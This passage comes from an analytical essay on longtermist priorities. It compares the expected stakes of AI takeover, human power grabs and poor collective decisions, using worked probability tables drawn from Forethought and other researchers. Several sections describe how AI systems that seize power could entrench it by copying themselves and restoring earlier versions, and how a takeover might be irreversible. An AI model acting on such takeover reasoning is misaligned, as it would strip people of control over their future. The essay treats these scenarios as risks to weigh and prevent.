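MacAskill doesn't put figures on the risk at each step, but the argument depends on them. If the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power at every step, they will almost certainly fall in the end. But because each step is twice as long as the last, 20 steps would take more than ten million years, and the leaders would have a 12% chance of lasting that long. If the risk also halved each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, they would have about an 81% chance of never losing power. If every step lasted only 10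 years and the risk stayed at 10%, their chance of keeping power for a thousand years would be about 0.003%. Escape velocity therefore requires the leaders' security to increase faster than new threats appear.

Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* adds that control can deepen as well as last longer, and that nobody has to plan this. A group might first secure its hold on office and only later fix particular laws or values, so the decisive moment could come well before anyone can make a regime permanent. MacAskill thinks the founders of the United States may turn out to have shaped the far future, if their country builds superintelligence first and AI then enforces institutions based on their ideas. A short pause for reflection could likewise lead to a longer one, if people used it to discover that they needed more time.

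### Which losses people could reverse

An AI takeover seems the hardest to reverse. The systems in control wouldn't age, could copy themselves, and might restore earlier versions if their goals began to drift. Greaves and MacAskill think such control could last as long as civilisation does. The systems might still fight one another, or fail to align the more capable systems they build with their own goals. But either would be more likely to put a different AI in charge than to return power to humans, who might be dead or helpless. People would have a better chance of recovering if the AI systems seized power while they still depended on human workers to keep the electricity running.

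A human ruler could lose control in more ways. He might die before anyone learned to stop ageing, fall out with his allies, leave no clear successor, face a revolt or decide to give up power. Forethought accepts that many futures could remain open even under a world dictator. But obedient AI would make a revolt much harder, and superintelligent advisers could tell him how to stay in power for as long as he liked. A longer lifespan would give him a selfish reason to stay. He could still decide to give up power after a revolt was no longer possible, unless he had edited his own mind to prevent it.

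A society doesn't always recover when a dictatorship ends. A rival could take the ruler's place, or his AI systems could seize control. Even if a free society replaced him, he might already have divided up the galaxies or designed most of the minds alive.

Collective mistakes vary more in how long they last. If nobody holds all the power, people can repeal a bad law or stop a cruel practice once they see the harm. But they couldn't easily take galaxies back from owners able to defend them, or cancel a treaty that every army enforces automatically. Society might not even want to correct a mistake in the design of digital minds if those minds made up most of the population and liked the way they were.

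Competition could also do lasting damage. Assadi suggests that if technology eventually stops improving, whichever way of life competes best at that point may stay dominant indefinitely. Even if people and AI systems later gained the power to choose their future, competition might already have changed the values guiding their choice.

### Adding duration to the calculation

The chance of recovery enters the comparison through the conditional values. Let r be the probability that a ruler's control ends and the future recovers, D the value of the future if his control never ends, and R its value after a recovery. Then

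V_H = (1 − r)·D + r·R

Suppose that the future is worth 0.02 under a ruler's control, and that there is a 3-in-8 chance that his control ends and its value returns to 0.10. V_H is then (5/8 × 0.02) + (3/8 × 0.10) = 0.0125 + 0.0375 = 0.05. These inputs are invented, but they show how much V_H can depend on recovery, which supplies three quarters of the total here. If the chance of recovery were 1 in 8, V_H would be 0.03. If the chance stayed at 3 in 8 but the ruler did enough lasting damage to reduce the value of the recovered future to 0.06, V_H would be 0.035. The formula assumes that recovery comes early enough that the lost time doesn't matter.

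An AI that used the universe exactly as well as this ruler would also create a future worth 0.02 if people never recovered from its takeover. With a 1% chance of recovery, V_A would be about 0.021. The future after the human power grab would be worth more than twice as much, entirely because the power grab was easier to reverse.

V_H now includes duration, so adjusting the probability for duration as well would count it twice. Suppose the chance of a human power grab is 8%, and the future would be worth 0.10 without one. The expected loss is 0.08 × (0.10 − 0.05), or 0.004. Counting only permanent power grabs, which have a probability of 5% and lead to futures worth 0.02, gives 0.05 × (0.10 − 0.02), also 0.004. But combining the 5% with the V_H of 0.05 gives 0.0025, which is too low because it allows for recovery twice.

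This mistake is easy to make with published figures. Carlsmith's fifth premise requires permanent disempowerment, and Stead and Hobbs count only concentrations of power that nobody can meaningfully reverse, so both definitions already exclude cases in which people recover. The AI Futures Project's range of 2% to 20% is for a company head becoming dictator, whether or not he stays one. The value of the alternative needs similar care, because a world that prevents one power grab may suffer another later, and the 0.10 has to include that possibility.

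### Whether present efforts would wash out

A common objection is that the effects of what people do now will fade, or become impossible to predict, long before the distant future. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* calls this the washing-out hypothesis. If it is true, the expected differences between our options shrink so quickly with time that near-term effects matter most.

Good evidence supports the objection. Tarsney cites research in which political experts' accuracy fell towards chance, but stayed above it, when they forecast about five years ahead. Small events can have large and unpredictable consequences, and hardly anyone has predicted the effects of their actions even a few centuries ahead. The Latecomer's *Don't Make Moral Calculations Based on the Far Future* argues that guesses about the world in a billion years can never justify an estimate of how good a present action is,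 so we should give no weight to the wellbeing of anyone who might live then.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that the effects of an action need not fade over time if the world could soon settle into one of several lasting states. People who can make a better state more likely don't have to predict the details of what follows. For example, someone who prevents a permanent dictatorship can't know what free people will do in a million years, but they only have to expect it to be better, on average, than what the dictator would have done.

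Some people accept the objection but make an exception for human extinction, which looks permanent. Forethought questions this exception. If most other mammals survived, MacAskill puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation at more than 50%. If no species did, he sees about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of space. If both chances are 50%, our region would stay empty in only a quarter of cases. Someone who had no idea which civilisation would be best should therefore value preventing extinction about a quarter as much as they might have thought.

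That person would also have no long-term reason to prevent an AI takeover, because the AI systems would probably build a civilisation of their own. Anyone who considers an AI takeover a long-term disaster must believe that people can predict which of two civilisations would be better. MacAskill sees no strong reason to allow this prediction but reject similar ones about, for example, whether the world would be better if one country dominated it rather than another.

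This is a good reply to people who worry only about AI takeover, but it doesn't help anyone work out what to do. Tarsney points out that some features of society may be about to lock in without our knowing which ones or how to influence them. His models support longtermism for people who simply maximise expected value, but on some plausible assumptions that result depends heavily on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

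MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future (how widely the possible values are spread) to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. This estimate is a personal judgement, and it leaves about two thirds of the variance for later generations.

Washing out probably affects attempts to improve collective decisions most, because later generations can undo so many of them. It could therefore change how the three outcomes compare, whereas reducing every long-term effect equally would only weaken the case for longtermism. In the earlier invented example, reforms that raised V_C from 0.3 to 0.4 gained about four times as much as preventing every AI takeover. If those reforms had less than about a 24% chance of lasting, and achieved nothing if they didn't last, preventing AI takeovers would gain more.

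## Combining the estimates and finding what drives the result

Once the value assigned to each of the three outcomes accounts for possible recovery, comparing them requires only a probability and a value for each. The example below uses illustrative inputs. Most fall within the ranges in earlier sections, but nobody has measured any of them, so the results that matter are those that hold even when the inputs change a lot.

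### A full example

Suppose that AI systems take over with a probability of 20%. If they don't, there is a 10% chance of a human power grab, which makes p_H 8% and leaves 72% for futures with neither. An AI takeover leads to a future worth nothing and a human power grab to one worth 0.05. A future without a takeover is worth 0.10 on average, which is close to MacAskill's own view. The expected value of the future is then

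EV = (0.20 × 0) + (0.08 × 0.05) + (0.72 × 0.10) = 0.076

| Outcome | Probability | Conditional value | Shortfall from the ceiling | Gain from prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 20% | 0 | 0.200 | 0.019 |
| Human power grab | 8% | 0.05 | 0.076 | 0.004 |
| Future without a takeover | 72% | 0.10 | 0.648 | not applicable |

If people prevent an AI takeover, there is still a 10% chance of a human power grab and a 90% chance of neither. The resulting future is therefore worth 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.095 on average, and preventing every AI takeover gains 0.20 × 0.095 = 0.019. In this example, human power grabs happen only in worlds that have already avoided an AI takeover, so preventing a power grab leads to a future with neither. Preventing all of them gains 0.08 × (0.10 − 0.05) = 0.004. If some of those worlds had an AI takeover instead, in the usual proportions, the gain would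 be only about 0.002.

The stakes of AI takeover are about ten times smaller on the second measure because preventing a takeover leads to a future worth 0.095 rather than 1. The difference comes entirely from a low estimate of how well people would use the future if they kept control of it, and doesn't require AI takeover to be unlikely or harmless.

Changing the other inputs makes much less difference. If AI systems achieved 10% to 30% of the value of human control, as Greenblatt guessed, preventing AI takeover would gain between 0.013 and 0.017. The gain would be about 0.005 if p_A were 5% and about 0.024 if it were 25%. All of these gains are small compared with the 0.648 from raising V_C from 0.10 to 1.

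### How good would other futures have to be?

That comparison changes if ordinary futures are better. Suppose that a human power grab always halves the value of the future, so V_H is half of V_C, and that V_A stays at zero:

| V_C | Preventing AI takeover | Preventing human power grabs | Raising V_C to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.648 |
| 0.30 | 0.057 | 0.012 | 0.504 |
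| 0.60 | 0.114 | 0.024 | 0.288 |
| 0.79 | 0.150 | 0.032 | 0.151 |
| 0.90 | 0.171 | 0.036 | 0.072 |

A better ordinary future gives people more to lose in a takeover and leaves less room for improvement. The replacement for an AI takeover is worth 0.9·V_C + 0.1·(V_C/2), or 0.95·V_C, so preventing every AI takeover gains 0.19·V_C. Raising V_C to the ceiling gains 0.72·(1 − V_C). Preventing AI takeover is therefore worth more only if

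0.19·V_C > 0.72·(1 − V_C)

which means that V_C must exceed 0.72/0.91, or about 0.79.

This break-even value is close to 1 − p_A if AI takeovers lead to worthless futures and human power grabs are fairly rare. It is about 0.95 if p_A is 5%, 0.49 if p_A is 50% and 0.19 if p_A is 80%. Someone who considers AI takeover nearly certain can therefore prioritize it even if they expect people to achieve only a modest share of the value of a best feasible future. Someone who puts the probability at 20% would have to expect people to achieve about four fifths of that value.

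Nobody can prevent every takeover or raise V_C all the way to the ceiling. If one programme prevents a tenth of AI takeovers and another closes a tenth of the gap in V_C, both gains shrink equally and the break-even stays at 0.79. But people may be able to make much more progress on one problem than on the other. If a is the fraction of AI takeovers that a programme prevents and c is the fraction of the gap in V_C that another programme closes, preventing AI takeover gains more when

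a × 0.19·V_C > c × 0.72·(1 − V_C)

At a V_C of 0.10, the share of AI takeovers prevented (a) would have to be about 34 times the share of the gap closed (c) for the two gains to be equal. Preventing a tenth of AI takeovers gains 0.0019, and so does closing 0.3% of the gap, which would raise V_C from 0.10 to less than 0.103. At a V_C of 0.60, a would only have to be about 2.5 times c. If a were ten times c, preventing takeovers would gain more than raising V_C whenever V_C was above about 0.27.

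Progress on one problem also makes progress on the other more valuable. If reforms raised V_C from 0.10 to 0.20 and left V_H at 0.05, preventing every AI takeover would gain 0.037 instead of 0.019. Similarly, raising V_C is worth more when a takeover is less likely. The table compares the two projects separately, but succeeding at both would gain more than the sum of their entries.

### Published estimates of the same quantities

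The closest published attempt at the whole comparison is Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by MacAskill and Mia Taylor. To help decide whether people should plan for AI to automate all AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045, they each estimated how good the future would be under each timeline if AI didn't take over. Their scale runs from 0 for a future after an AI takeover to 1 for the best achievable future, according to a footnote in the forum copy, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*.

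They assume that nearly all expected value lies in near-best futures and that any of four failures would make such a future very unlikely. They then multiply the chances of avoiding each failure, assuming that society has avoided the ones before it. For 2035, they give these figures:

| Chance of | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| avoiding control by fewer than 20 people | 80% | 86.5% |
| avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 96% | 97% |
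| giving power to enough people with good enough values | 65% | 19.5% |
| avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 55% | 41.6% |
| **Value of the future without an AI takeover** | **0.27** | **0.068** |

"Good enough" values are those that would lead people to the right moral view after careful reflection. This row accounts for most of the fourfold difference between the two results. Taylor and MacAskill roughly agree about the risk of power grabs and other catastrophes, but she thinks good enough values are more than three times as likely as he does.

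Taylor's calculation for power concentration shows how she built the estimates. For 2027, she gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive lead over every other country and China a 10% chance. She puts the risk of extreme power concentration at 22% if the US leads and about 50% if China does. The overall risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%. For 2035, she expects less danger within the US but a larger chance that China leads, and the overall risk falls to about 20%.

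Taylor and MacAskill both get lower values for the other two dates, 2027 and 2045. Taylor gets 0.21 and 0.14, and MacAskill gets 0.044 and 0.043. (Taylor's rounded inputs for 2045 multiply to about 0.16.) An early date makes extreme power concentration more likely, while a late one gives authoritarian countries more influence. Taylor and MacAskill say they could easily have ranked the dates differently with a slightly different model or on a different day, and they call several of their inputs "illegible guesses".

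The structure of the model also affects the results. Taylor and MacAskill count every partly good future as nearly worthless, which makes the results too low. But they also assume that society will certainly reach a near-best future if it avoids all four failures, which makes the results too high.

The note doesn't estimate the probability of an AI takeover or compare the three outcomes, but its figures make a comparison possible. Add a 20% chance of AI takeover and treat futures with fewer than 20 rulers as worthless, as the model roughly does. Taylor's figures for 2035 then imply a V_C of about 0.34, and MacAskill's imply about 0.08:

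| Gain from | Taylor's figures | MacAskill's figures |
|---|---|---|
| preventing every AI takeover | 0.055 | 0.014 |
| preventing every human power grab | 0.055 | 0.008 |
| raising V_C to the ceiling | 0.42 | 0.64 |

On Taylor's figures, human power grabs matter as much as AI takeovers, because she gives them a higher probability than the worked example uses and the model assigns them no value. In both sets of figures, V_C is far below the break-even value, which is 0.80 here. Taylor's figures don't independently confirm the worked example, whose V_C also comes from MacAskill. But the ranking changes little even though Taylor's V_C is more than three times as high.

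### Where the uncertainty lies

Futures without a takeover can have an average value of 0.10 and still differ widely. If one in ten is worth 0.91 and the other nine are worth 0.01 each, the average is still 0.10, so none of the gains in the worked example change. But people who knew that nobody had seized control would then know very little about how good the future will be.

The variance of the future's value has two parts, one from differences within each outcome and one from differences between the outcomes' averages:

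total variance = Σ p_i·Var_i + Σ p_i·(V_i − EV)²

The variance among futures without a takeover is 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.91 − 0.01)², or 0.0729. They have a probability of 72%, so they contribute 0.0525. If every AI takeover leads to a future worth exactly 0 and every human power grab to one worth exactly 0.05, there is no variance within those outcomes. The part between outcomes is

0.20 × (0 − 0.076)² + 0.08 × (0.05 − 0.076)² + 0.72 × (0.10 − 0.076)² ≈ 0.0016

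About 97% of the total variance therefore comes from differences among futures without a takeover. Learning which of the three outcomes will happen would remove only 3% of the total variance.

This result would reverse if ordinary futures were reliably good. If half of the futures without a takeover were worth 0.5, the other half 0.7, and human power grabs 0.3, about 89% of the variance would lie between the outcomes. The share would also be high, at about 79%, if AI takeovers were terrible (V_A = −1) and everything else stayed the same. But if half of AI takeovers led to a future worth 0.5 and half to one worth −0.5, for an average of zero, they would contribute almost as much variance as futures without a takeover, and the differences between outcomes would be minor again.

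The calculation shows only that avoiding both kinds of takeover would leave most of the uncertainty in place. A large variance doesn't mean that people can influence the result. If how well the future goes depends on luck, for example because nobody can tell good values from bad ones in advance, effort spent on the most uncertain part of the future would be wasted.

### Are futures either worthless or nearly perfect?

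The futures without a takeover in the last example form two clusters, one almost worthless and one close to the best. Bostrom suggested that existential risk is most useful as a guide to action if futures in general form two such clusters. His rule of thumb, *Maxipok*, is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any that avoids existential catastrophe. In their Forethought paper on existential risk, MacAskill and Assadi call the assumption of two clusters *Dichotomy* and argue against it.

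Even if Dichotomy is true, AI takeover may not be the main problem. In the example, 65% of all futures avoid a takeover but still fall into the bad cluster, compared with 20% in which AI takes over. Takeover is the main way the future goes badly only if most futures that avoid it land in the good cluster. The three main arguments for Dichotomy differ on this point, since two suggest a high V_C and the third suggests a low one.

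One argument compares good societies to objects near a planet. An object that comes close enough falls in, and one that stays far enough away escapes. Similarly, any society that is good enough might keep improving until it is nearly ideal. MacAskill and Assadi describe a possible reason for this, which is that people eventually run out of things to buy for themselves. Suppose someone's satisfaction is

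1,000 × ln(x) + y

where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on doing good. They will spend the first 1,000 units of their wealth on themselves and everything else on doing good. Someone with 2,000 units gives half of it away, and someone with a million gives away 99.9%. Even people with a weak wish to do good would therefore spend nearly everything on it if they were rich enough.

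People who strongly want to spend on moral causes can still be wrong about them, and could spend the money on endless temples. Some selfish desires also have no limit when many people share them. One person who wants to be the richest in the world can stop once they are ahead of everyone else, but a thousand people who all want this will never stop.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of the paper, suggested that moral spending might still converge. People who want to do whatever is right, but aren't sure what that is, should come to hold more similar beliefs as they share evidence. The commenter conceded that this wouldn't work for people attached to a particular cause. For example, someone who wants to help chickens and someone who wants to help cows can agree on every fact and still want different things.

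Another argument for Dichotomy is that value has a ceiling that most surviving civilisations would nearly reach. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this ceiling has to fall within a fairly narrow range. It must be low enough for most futures to come close, but not so low that today's world is already close, because then people would have little to gain from a long future. They also doubt that there is a matching limit on how bad things can get. If a solar system full of beings in agony grew ten times larger, it would seem many times worse. Some futures could then be far below zero, by widely varying amounts, so the range of possible futures would not form two clusters.

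The remaining argument relies on the earlier claim that the best uses of resources are vastly better than the rest. MacAskill and Assadi specify that other likely uses with positive value must produce, on average, less than a thousandth as much value as the best ones. The claim supports Dichotomy but lowers V_C, unless there is reason to expect people to find and choose the best uses.

The evidence from human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. But people's sense of brightness, loudness and weight rises much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and there are some signs that pleasure works the same way. MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and three days of the best possible experience, followed by almost ten years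 of neutral existence. Three days is about 0.08% of ten years, so anyone who prefers the ten good years seems to think the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best they have had.

People may be unable to imagine how much better the best uses could be. Natural selection would have favored making extreme pain easy to cause, since an animal can lose all its chances of having offspring within minutes, but few events could improve those chances as quickly. Other minds might therefore be capable of joys as intense as our worst pains. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about whether the best uses are that much better.

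They think Dichotomy would probably fail even if the claim were true, because different groups may divide up space. If groups that use resources in the best way control 30% of the galaxies, the future is worth about 0.3. People could then improve the future by slightly increasing those groups' share before the division, without preventing any catastrophe.

A commenter replied that dividing space among a vast number of groups might support Dichotomy. Suppose that each of 10,000 equal territories independently has a 10% chance of using its resources in the best way. The total value will almost certainly be between 0.09 and 0.11. If nobody can influence the 10% chance, all that matters is surviving until the division. But if better public debate before the division raised that chance to 12%, the value of the future would reliably rise by a fifth.

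Another commenter thought that MacAskill and Assadi had attacked too strong a claim, because Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, which can be useful without always being right. The commenter proposed a weaker version of Dichotomy, on which most things that could permanently push the future away from the best outcomes would leave it less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. Each of these would count as an existential catastrophe, so someone who follows Maxipok would also try to prevent permanent collective mistakes. The disagreement with MacAskill and Assadi would then be mainly about how many permanent changes make the future moderately worse or better rather than almost worthless.

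### How moral views change the result

The worked example suits someone with a roughly linear view who cares about the whole long-term future. Other moral views can rank the three outcomes very differently, even if everyone agrees about what will happen.

For someone with an easily satisfied bounded view, most futures without a takeover might already be close to the maximum value. If V_C is 0.95, V_H is half of that and V_A is zero, preventing AI takeover gains 0.181, preventing human power grabs gains 0.038, and perfecting futures without a takeover gains 0.036. But on this view, an AI takeover that left people comfortable on Earth would lose little value. If V_A rose above about 0.71, preventing human power grabs would gain more than preventing AI takeover.

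In a related economic analysis, *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) compare a fully automated economy that serves human interests perfectly with scenarios in which AI causes human extinction, immediately or later. In the good scenario, the economy could grow about as fast as computing hardware, which they put at 20–30% a year. They find that a planner acting for humanity should spend heavily to reduce even a small risk of extinction. If the planner couldn't reduce the risk to zero, it would often be better not to build such AI.

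This second conclusion changes only if people's wellbeing at any given time can rise without limit, because enormous wealth can then outweigh some risk of extinction. Even then, a planner would pay a lot to reduce that risk. Growiec and Prettner count people voluntarily handing decisions to AI as an AI takeover, and they leave out deliberate misuse of AI by humans. Their model helps with deciding whether to build advanced AI, but it therefore can't rank AI takeovers against human power grabs.

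Someone who cares mainly about people now alive would probably start with deaths. In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that an AI takeover would kill about half of all people in expectation. With eight billion people and a p_A of 20%, that is 800 million expected deaths. Human power grabs, at a probability of 8%, would cause 640 million expected deaths even if every new ruler killed everyone. In futures with neither an AI takeover nor a human power grab, wars, pandemics and other disasters would have to kill about 14% of people in expectation to be as bad. On this view, AI takeover is clearly the biggest concern, and what happens to distant galaxies doesn't matter.

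Giving heavy weight to suffering can make preventing human power grabs the top priority. Davidson's concern that human rulers may be crueller than AI is a reason to test a negative V_H. If V_H is −0.5, preventing human power grabs gains 0.08 × (0.10 + 0.5), or 0.048. The future that replaces an AI takeover is then worth 0.9 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.04, so preventing AI takeover gains 0.008.

| Assumption | Preventing AI takeover | Preventing human power grabs | Raising V_C to the ceiling |
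|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.648 |
| Easily satisfied bounded view | 0.181 | 0.038 | 0.036 |
| V_H = −0.5 | 0.008 | 0.048 | 0.648 |
| V_H and V_A both −0.5 | 0.108 | 0.048 | 0.648 |

Human power grabs rank above AI takeovers once V_H falls below −0.1. If V_H fell below −0.9, preventing AI takeovers would do harm unless people also made human power grabs less likely, because the small chance of a cruel ruler would outweigh the benefit of the other 90% of cases. But someone who gives suffering a lot of weight should apply that weight to AI takeovers too. With V_H at −0.5, AI takeovers rank above human power grabs again if V_A is below −0.2, as it might be if an AI built vast numbers of workers that feel pain.

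V_H would be −0.5 if nine rulers in ten created a future worth 0.05 and the tenth created one about 5.5 times as bad as the best feasible future is good. If only one ruler in 20 created a horrible future, it would have to be about 11 times as bad. MacAskill's draft estimate that bad things deserve four to ten times as much weight as good ones makes a ratio of 5.5 possible. But the tenth ruler would also have to devote much of the reachable universe to cruelty, and many cruel people might be satisfied with tormenting the people around them.

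One commenter on *Against Maxipok* doubted that the far future would contain vast numbers of lives not worth living, because people could choose to end such lives. The commenter made an exception for suffering that someone creates as a threat. Sadistic rulers seem to be another exception, since they would presumably stop their victims from killing themselves. The argument also doesn't cover beings that can suffer but can't understand death or bring it about.

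### Why averaging across moral views is difficult

Someone unsure which moral view is right might average the results, weighting each view by its probability of being correct. Suppose they are 90% confident in the easily satisfied bounded view and 10% confident in the linear view of the worked example. Preventing AI takeover then gains 0.9 × 0.181 + 0.1 × 0.019, or about 0.165. Raising V_C to the ceiling gains 0.9 × 0.036 + 0.1 × 0.648, or about 0.097, so preventing AI takeover ranks first.

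This calculation gives a best feasible future a value of 1 on both views, but a supporter of the linear view could reasonably object that it is worth far more on theirs. Perhaps the scale should instead make something small, such as a stubbed toe, equally bad on both views and let the value of the best future differ. If the best feasible future were ten times as valuable on the linear view, preventing AI takeover would gain about 0.181 on average and raising V_C would gain 0.680. This would reverse the ranking without any change in the facts or in the person's confidence in each view.

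MacAskill and Assadi list several ways to put moral views on a common scale. Besides the two above, one could give every view the same gap between the best and worst possible outcomes, the same gap between the worst outcome and one with no value, or the same variance across all outcomes. Philosophers haven't agreed on which method is right, or even on whether such comparisons mean anything.

Some methods of averaging across views also lead to extreme results. Someone who gives some credence to a view on which the best uses of resources are a thousand times better than ordinary ones should probably also give some to views on which the best uses are 100,000 times or ten billion times better. It would be hard to justify being a hundred times more confident in each of these views than in the next. If the views agree about the value of ordinary things, each one may therefore add more to the average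 than the one before it. The average would then grow without limit as more extreme views are added, and the least plausible view on the list would decide which outcome matters most.

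## From the size of the stakes to priorities

Ranking the possible losses, even under a single moral view, doesn't settle what to work on. Poor collective decisions may put far more value at risk than takeovers. But a person might do more good by preventing takeovers if nobody knows how to improve collective decisions, or if thousands of people are already trying.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

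Researchers often compare problems by multiplying three factors. *Scale* is how much good it would do to solve a given share of a problem. *Tractability* is the share people would solve if they increased their total effort by a given percentage. *Neglectedness* is the percentage that one more person or dollar adds to that effort. An extra person increases a field of 100 people by 1% and a field of 10,000 by 0.01%. If the two problems are otherwise alike, that person does 100 times as much good in the smaller field.

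In Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), MacAskill and Trammell use these factors to compare Surviving with Flourishing. They guess that, compared with the risk of not surviving, the shortfall in Flourishing has about 100 times the scale and is 10 to 100 times more neglected, but 10 to 100 times less tractable.

MacAskill and Trammell think work on Flourishing will stay neglected because most people want to survive far more than they want distant galaxies to be used well. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, removing a 0.1% risk that everyone in the country dies is worth about $10,000 per person, or well over $1 trillion in total. MacAskill and Trammell don't expect anyone to spend that much, but they expect some of this demand to turn into funding for survival as the dangers become more obvious.

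This lack of interest may also make progress harder. It is easier to warn people about a danger they already want to avoid than to make them care about something new. Some people will resist, for example because they profit from owning AI systems and don't want those systems to have rights. A single company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic or pay for alignment research, but rules for space or digital minds usually require agreement between many governments. Some of these questions will also arise late, when AI can do most of the thinking about them, so early work may be irrelevant.

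MacAskill and Trammell are still fairly hopeful, largely because of what happened in AI safety. They once doubted that anyone could do much about AI takeover, and there was almost nowhere to work on it outside two small institutes. Research and new organisations changed that, and the field now has dozens of employers. Researchers made progress by studying the AI systems they had, long before dangerous ones existed. People could approach space the same way by working on rules for asteroid mining, which might set a precedent for other stars.

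### Why only the same ballpark?

If neglectedness and tractability cancel out, as MacAskill and Trammell think they approximately do, the factor of 100 from scale remains. But they conclude only that Flourishing is at least in the same ballpark of priority as Surviving. The table shows how many times more good an extra person would do by working on Flourishing, if its scale is 100 times greater:

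| Tractability of Flourishing | 10 times more neglected | 100 times more neglected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times lower | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 times lower | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 times lower | 1 | 10 |

Their own guesses all give results of at least 10. Work on Flourishing would have to be at least 1,000 times less tractable than work on Surviving for the two problems to deserve equal priority.

Forethought gives a reason to doubt that any worthwhile problem is so hard. Suppose each doubling of effort solves 10% of an ordinary problem. Solving 10% of a problem that is ten times less tractable would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the effort. If the problem were 1,000 times less tractable, the same increase in effort would solve only 0.1% of it. MacAskill and Trammell think truly intractable problems are usually impossible even in theory, or leave people with no idea where to start, and they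 don't think the main problems in Flourishing are like that. Even a 90% chance that nothing works would only reduce a result of 100 to 10.

Most of the discount must therefore come from elsewhere. One possible source is the figure for scale. Someone who puts Surviving at 65% and Flourishing at 50% gets a ratio of only 1.9 and should consider the two problems comparable. Another is time, since new fields take years to develop. MacAskill and Trammell wrote in August 2025 that work on Flourishing looks better if AI able to do nearly all human work is at least three years away, so the arrival of such AI before August 2028 would weaken their case.

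People might also distrust the whole method. MacAskill himself worries that abstract arguments can lead people astray. He isn't confident that Flourishing deserves more priority than Surviving, mainly because he is unsure how tractable Flourishing is.

These are reasonable grounds for caution, but neither MacAskill nor Trammell says how large a discount each one justifies. Anyone who accepts their three guesses as they stand should put Flourishing well ahead, so a person who thinks the two problems matter about equally must either think at least one guess is too favourable to Flourishing or give weight to something the calculation leaves out, such as special duties to people alive today.

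### Which worlds would people save?

The comparison of scale also assumes that a world rescued from catastrophe is as good as any other. In the earlier example, half of all worlds are well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a value of 19%. The other half are badly run, with a 38% risk and a value of 1%. Rescued worlds are then worth only 1.9% on average, compared with 10% across all worlds.

This makes the gap in scale much larger. Removing all the risk gains 0.2 × 1.9%, or 0.38 percentage points, instead of 2. Raising the 80% of worlds that survive anyway to the ceiling gains about 70 points, so the ratio between the two gains rises from 36 to about 185. The effect is smaller if the worlds differ less. If well-run worlds reached 12% and badly run ones 8%, a rescued world would still be worth 8.2% on average.

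But the example also makes good government look extremely valuable. Turning a badly run world into a well-run one lowers its risk and improves its future if it survives. Its expected value rises about thirtyfold, from 0.62 × 1%, or about 0.6%, to 0.98 × 19%, or about 18.6%.

The opposing argument was that more efficient programs would make AI more dangerous but a good future more valuable. Suppose high and low efficiency are equally likely. With high efficiency, the risk of AI takeover is 30% and the future would otherwise be worth 0.15. With low efficiency, the figures are 10% and 0.05. Three quarters of the takeovers prevented would then be in high-efficiency worlds, so the future saved by preventing a takeover is worth 0.125 on average, compared with 0.10 across all worlds.

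MacAskill and Trammell give this argument less weight because they are unsure how closely efficiency is linked to either the danger or the possible value. The link between bad government and catastrophe seems easier to believe, especially for disasters caused by carelessness. But a well-run world could still face a high risk of takeover if alignment were extremely hard, and preventing a takeover there would save a future well worth having.

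### Trading one risk for another

Some measures reduce one danger but increase another. Merging all advanced AI projects into one would end the race that tempts developers to neglect safety, but it would give the project's leaders enormous power. The earlier example valued an AI takeover at 0, a human power grab at 0.05 and a future with neither at 0.10. Suppose the merger reduces the chance of AI takeover by 2 percentage points. The futures that replace those takeovers are worth 0.095 on average, because a few of them are human power grabs, so the gain is 0.02 × 0.095, or 0.0019. Suppose the merger also shifts 3 percentage points of probability from futures with neither to human power grabs. Those futures are each worth 0.05 less, so the loss is 0.03 × 0.05, or 0.0015, and the net gain is about 0.0004.

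If V_H is 0.02 instead of 0.05, the same merger loses about 0.0006. The break-even value is just under 0.04, and nobody can estimate V_H precisely enough to know whether it is above or below that. Side effects on everyone else matter even more. If the merger made futures without a takeover 1% worse, reducing V_C from 0.10 to 0.099, the loss of about 0.0007 would cancel the original gain.

80,000 Hours accepts that concentrated power could have other benefits. If one country controlled everything, there would be no war between great powers, and if only one group had dangerous technology, fewer people could use it to make biological weapons. But getting there could itself be dangerous, because countries and companies that expected to lose everything would take bigger risks to win. Regulation, international agreements and better alignment methods might also reduce the same dangers without a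 dictator.

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests that concern for Flourishing makes plans for a single project look worse. If one project must lead, he prefers one that is shared among several companies within a country, run by a balanced coalition of democracies, or open to the whole world. He also thinks countries have good reason to share, because if superintelligence produces enormous wealth, a guaranteed 80% of it is much better for a country than an 80% chance of everything and a 20% chance of nothing.

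Someone who thinks human rule would be fairly good could find it attractive to accept a human takeover in order to avoid an AI takeover. When Davidson and colleagues announced their report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson wrote that because so few people work on preventing them, the work would be worthwhile even if human takeover were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover. One commenter replied that, on that assumption, a human takeover might be the best thing that could happen. If it loses 10% of the future's value but removes all risk of AI takeover, it is better than a more than 10% risk of losing everything.

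The commenter's arithmetic is right, but the argument works only if the ruler is very good. With a 20% risk of AI takeover, a human power grab would have to preserve more than 80% of V_C, and in the worked example it preserves half. The power grab would also have to end the risk of AI takeover, which a coup in one country might not do if other countries were still racing. Davidson replied that he had assumed work against coups wouldn't affect the chance of AI takeover. He agreed that people should be very cautious about measures that make AI takeover more likely. But he doesn't think measures against coups typically do that, and he would rather judge each measure separately.

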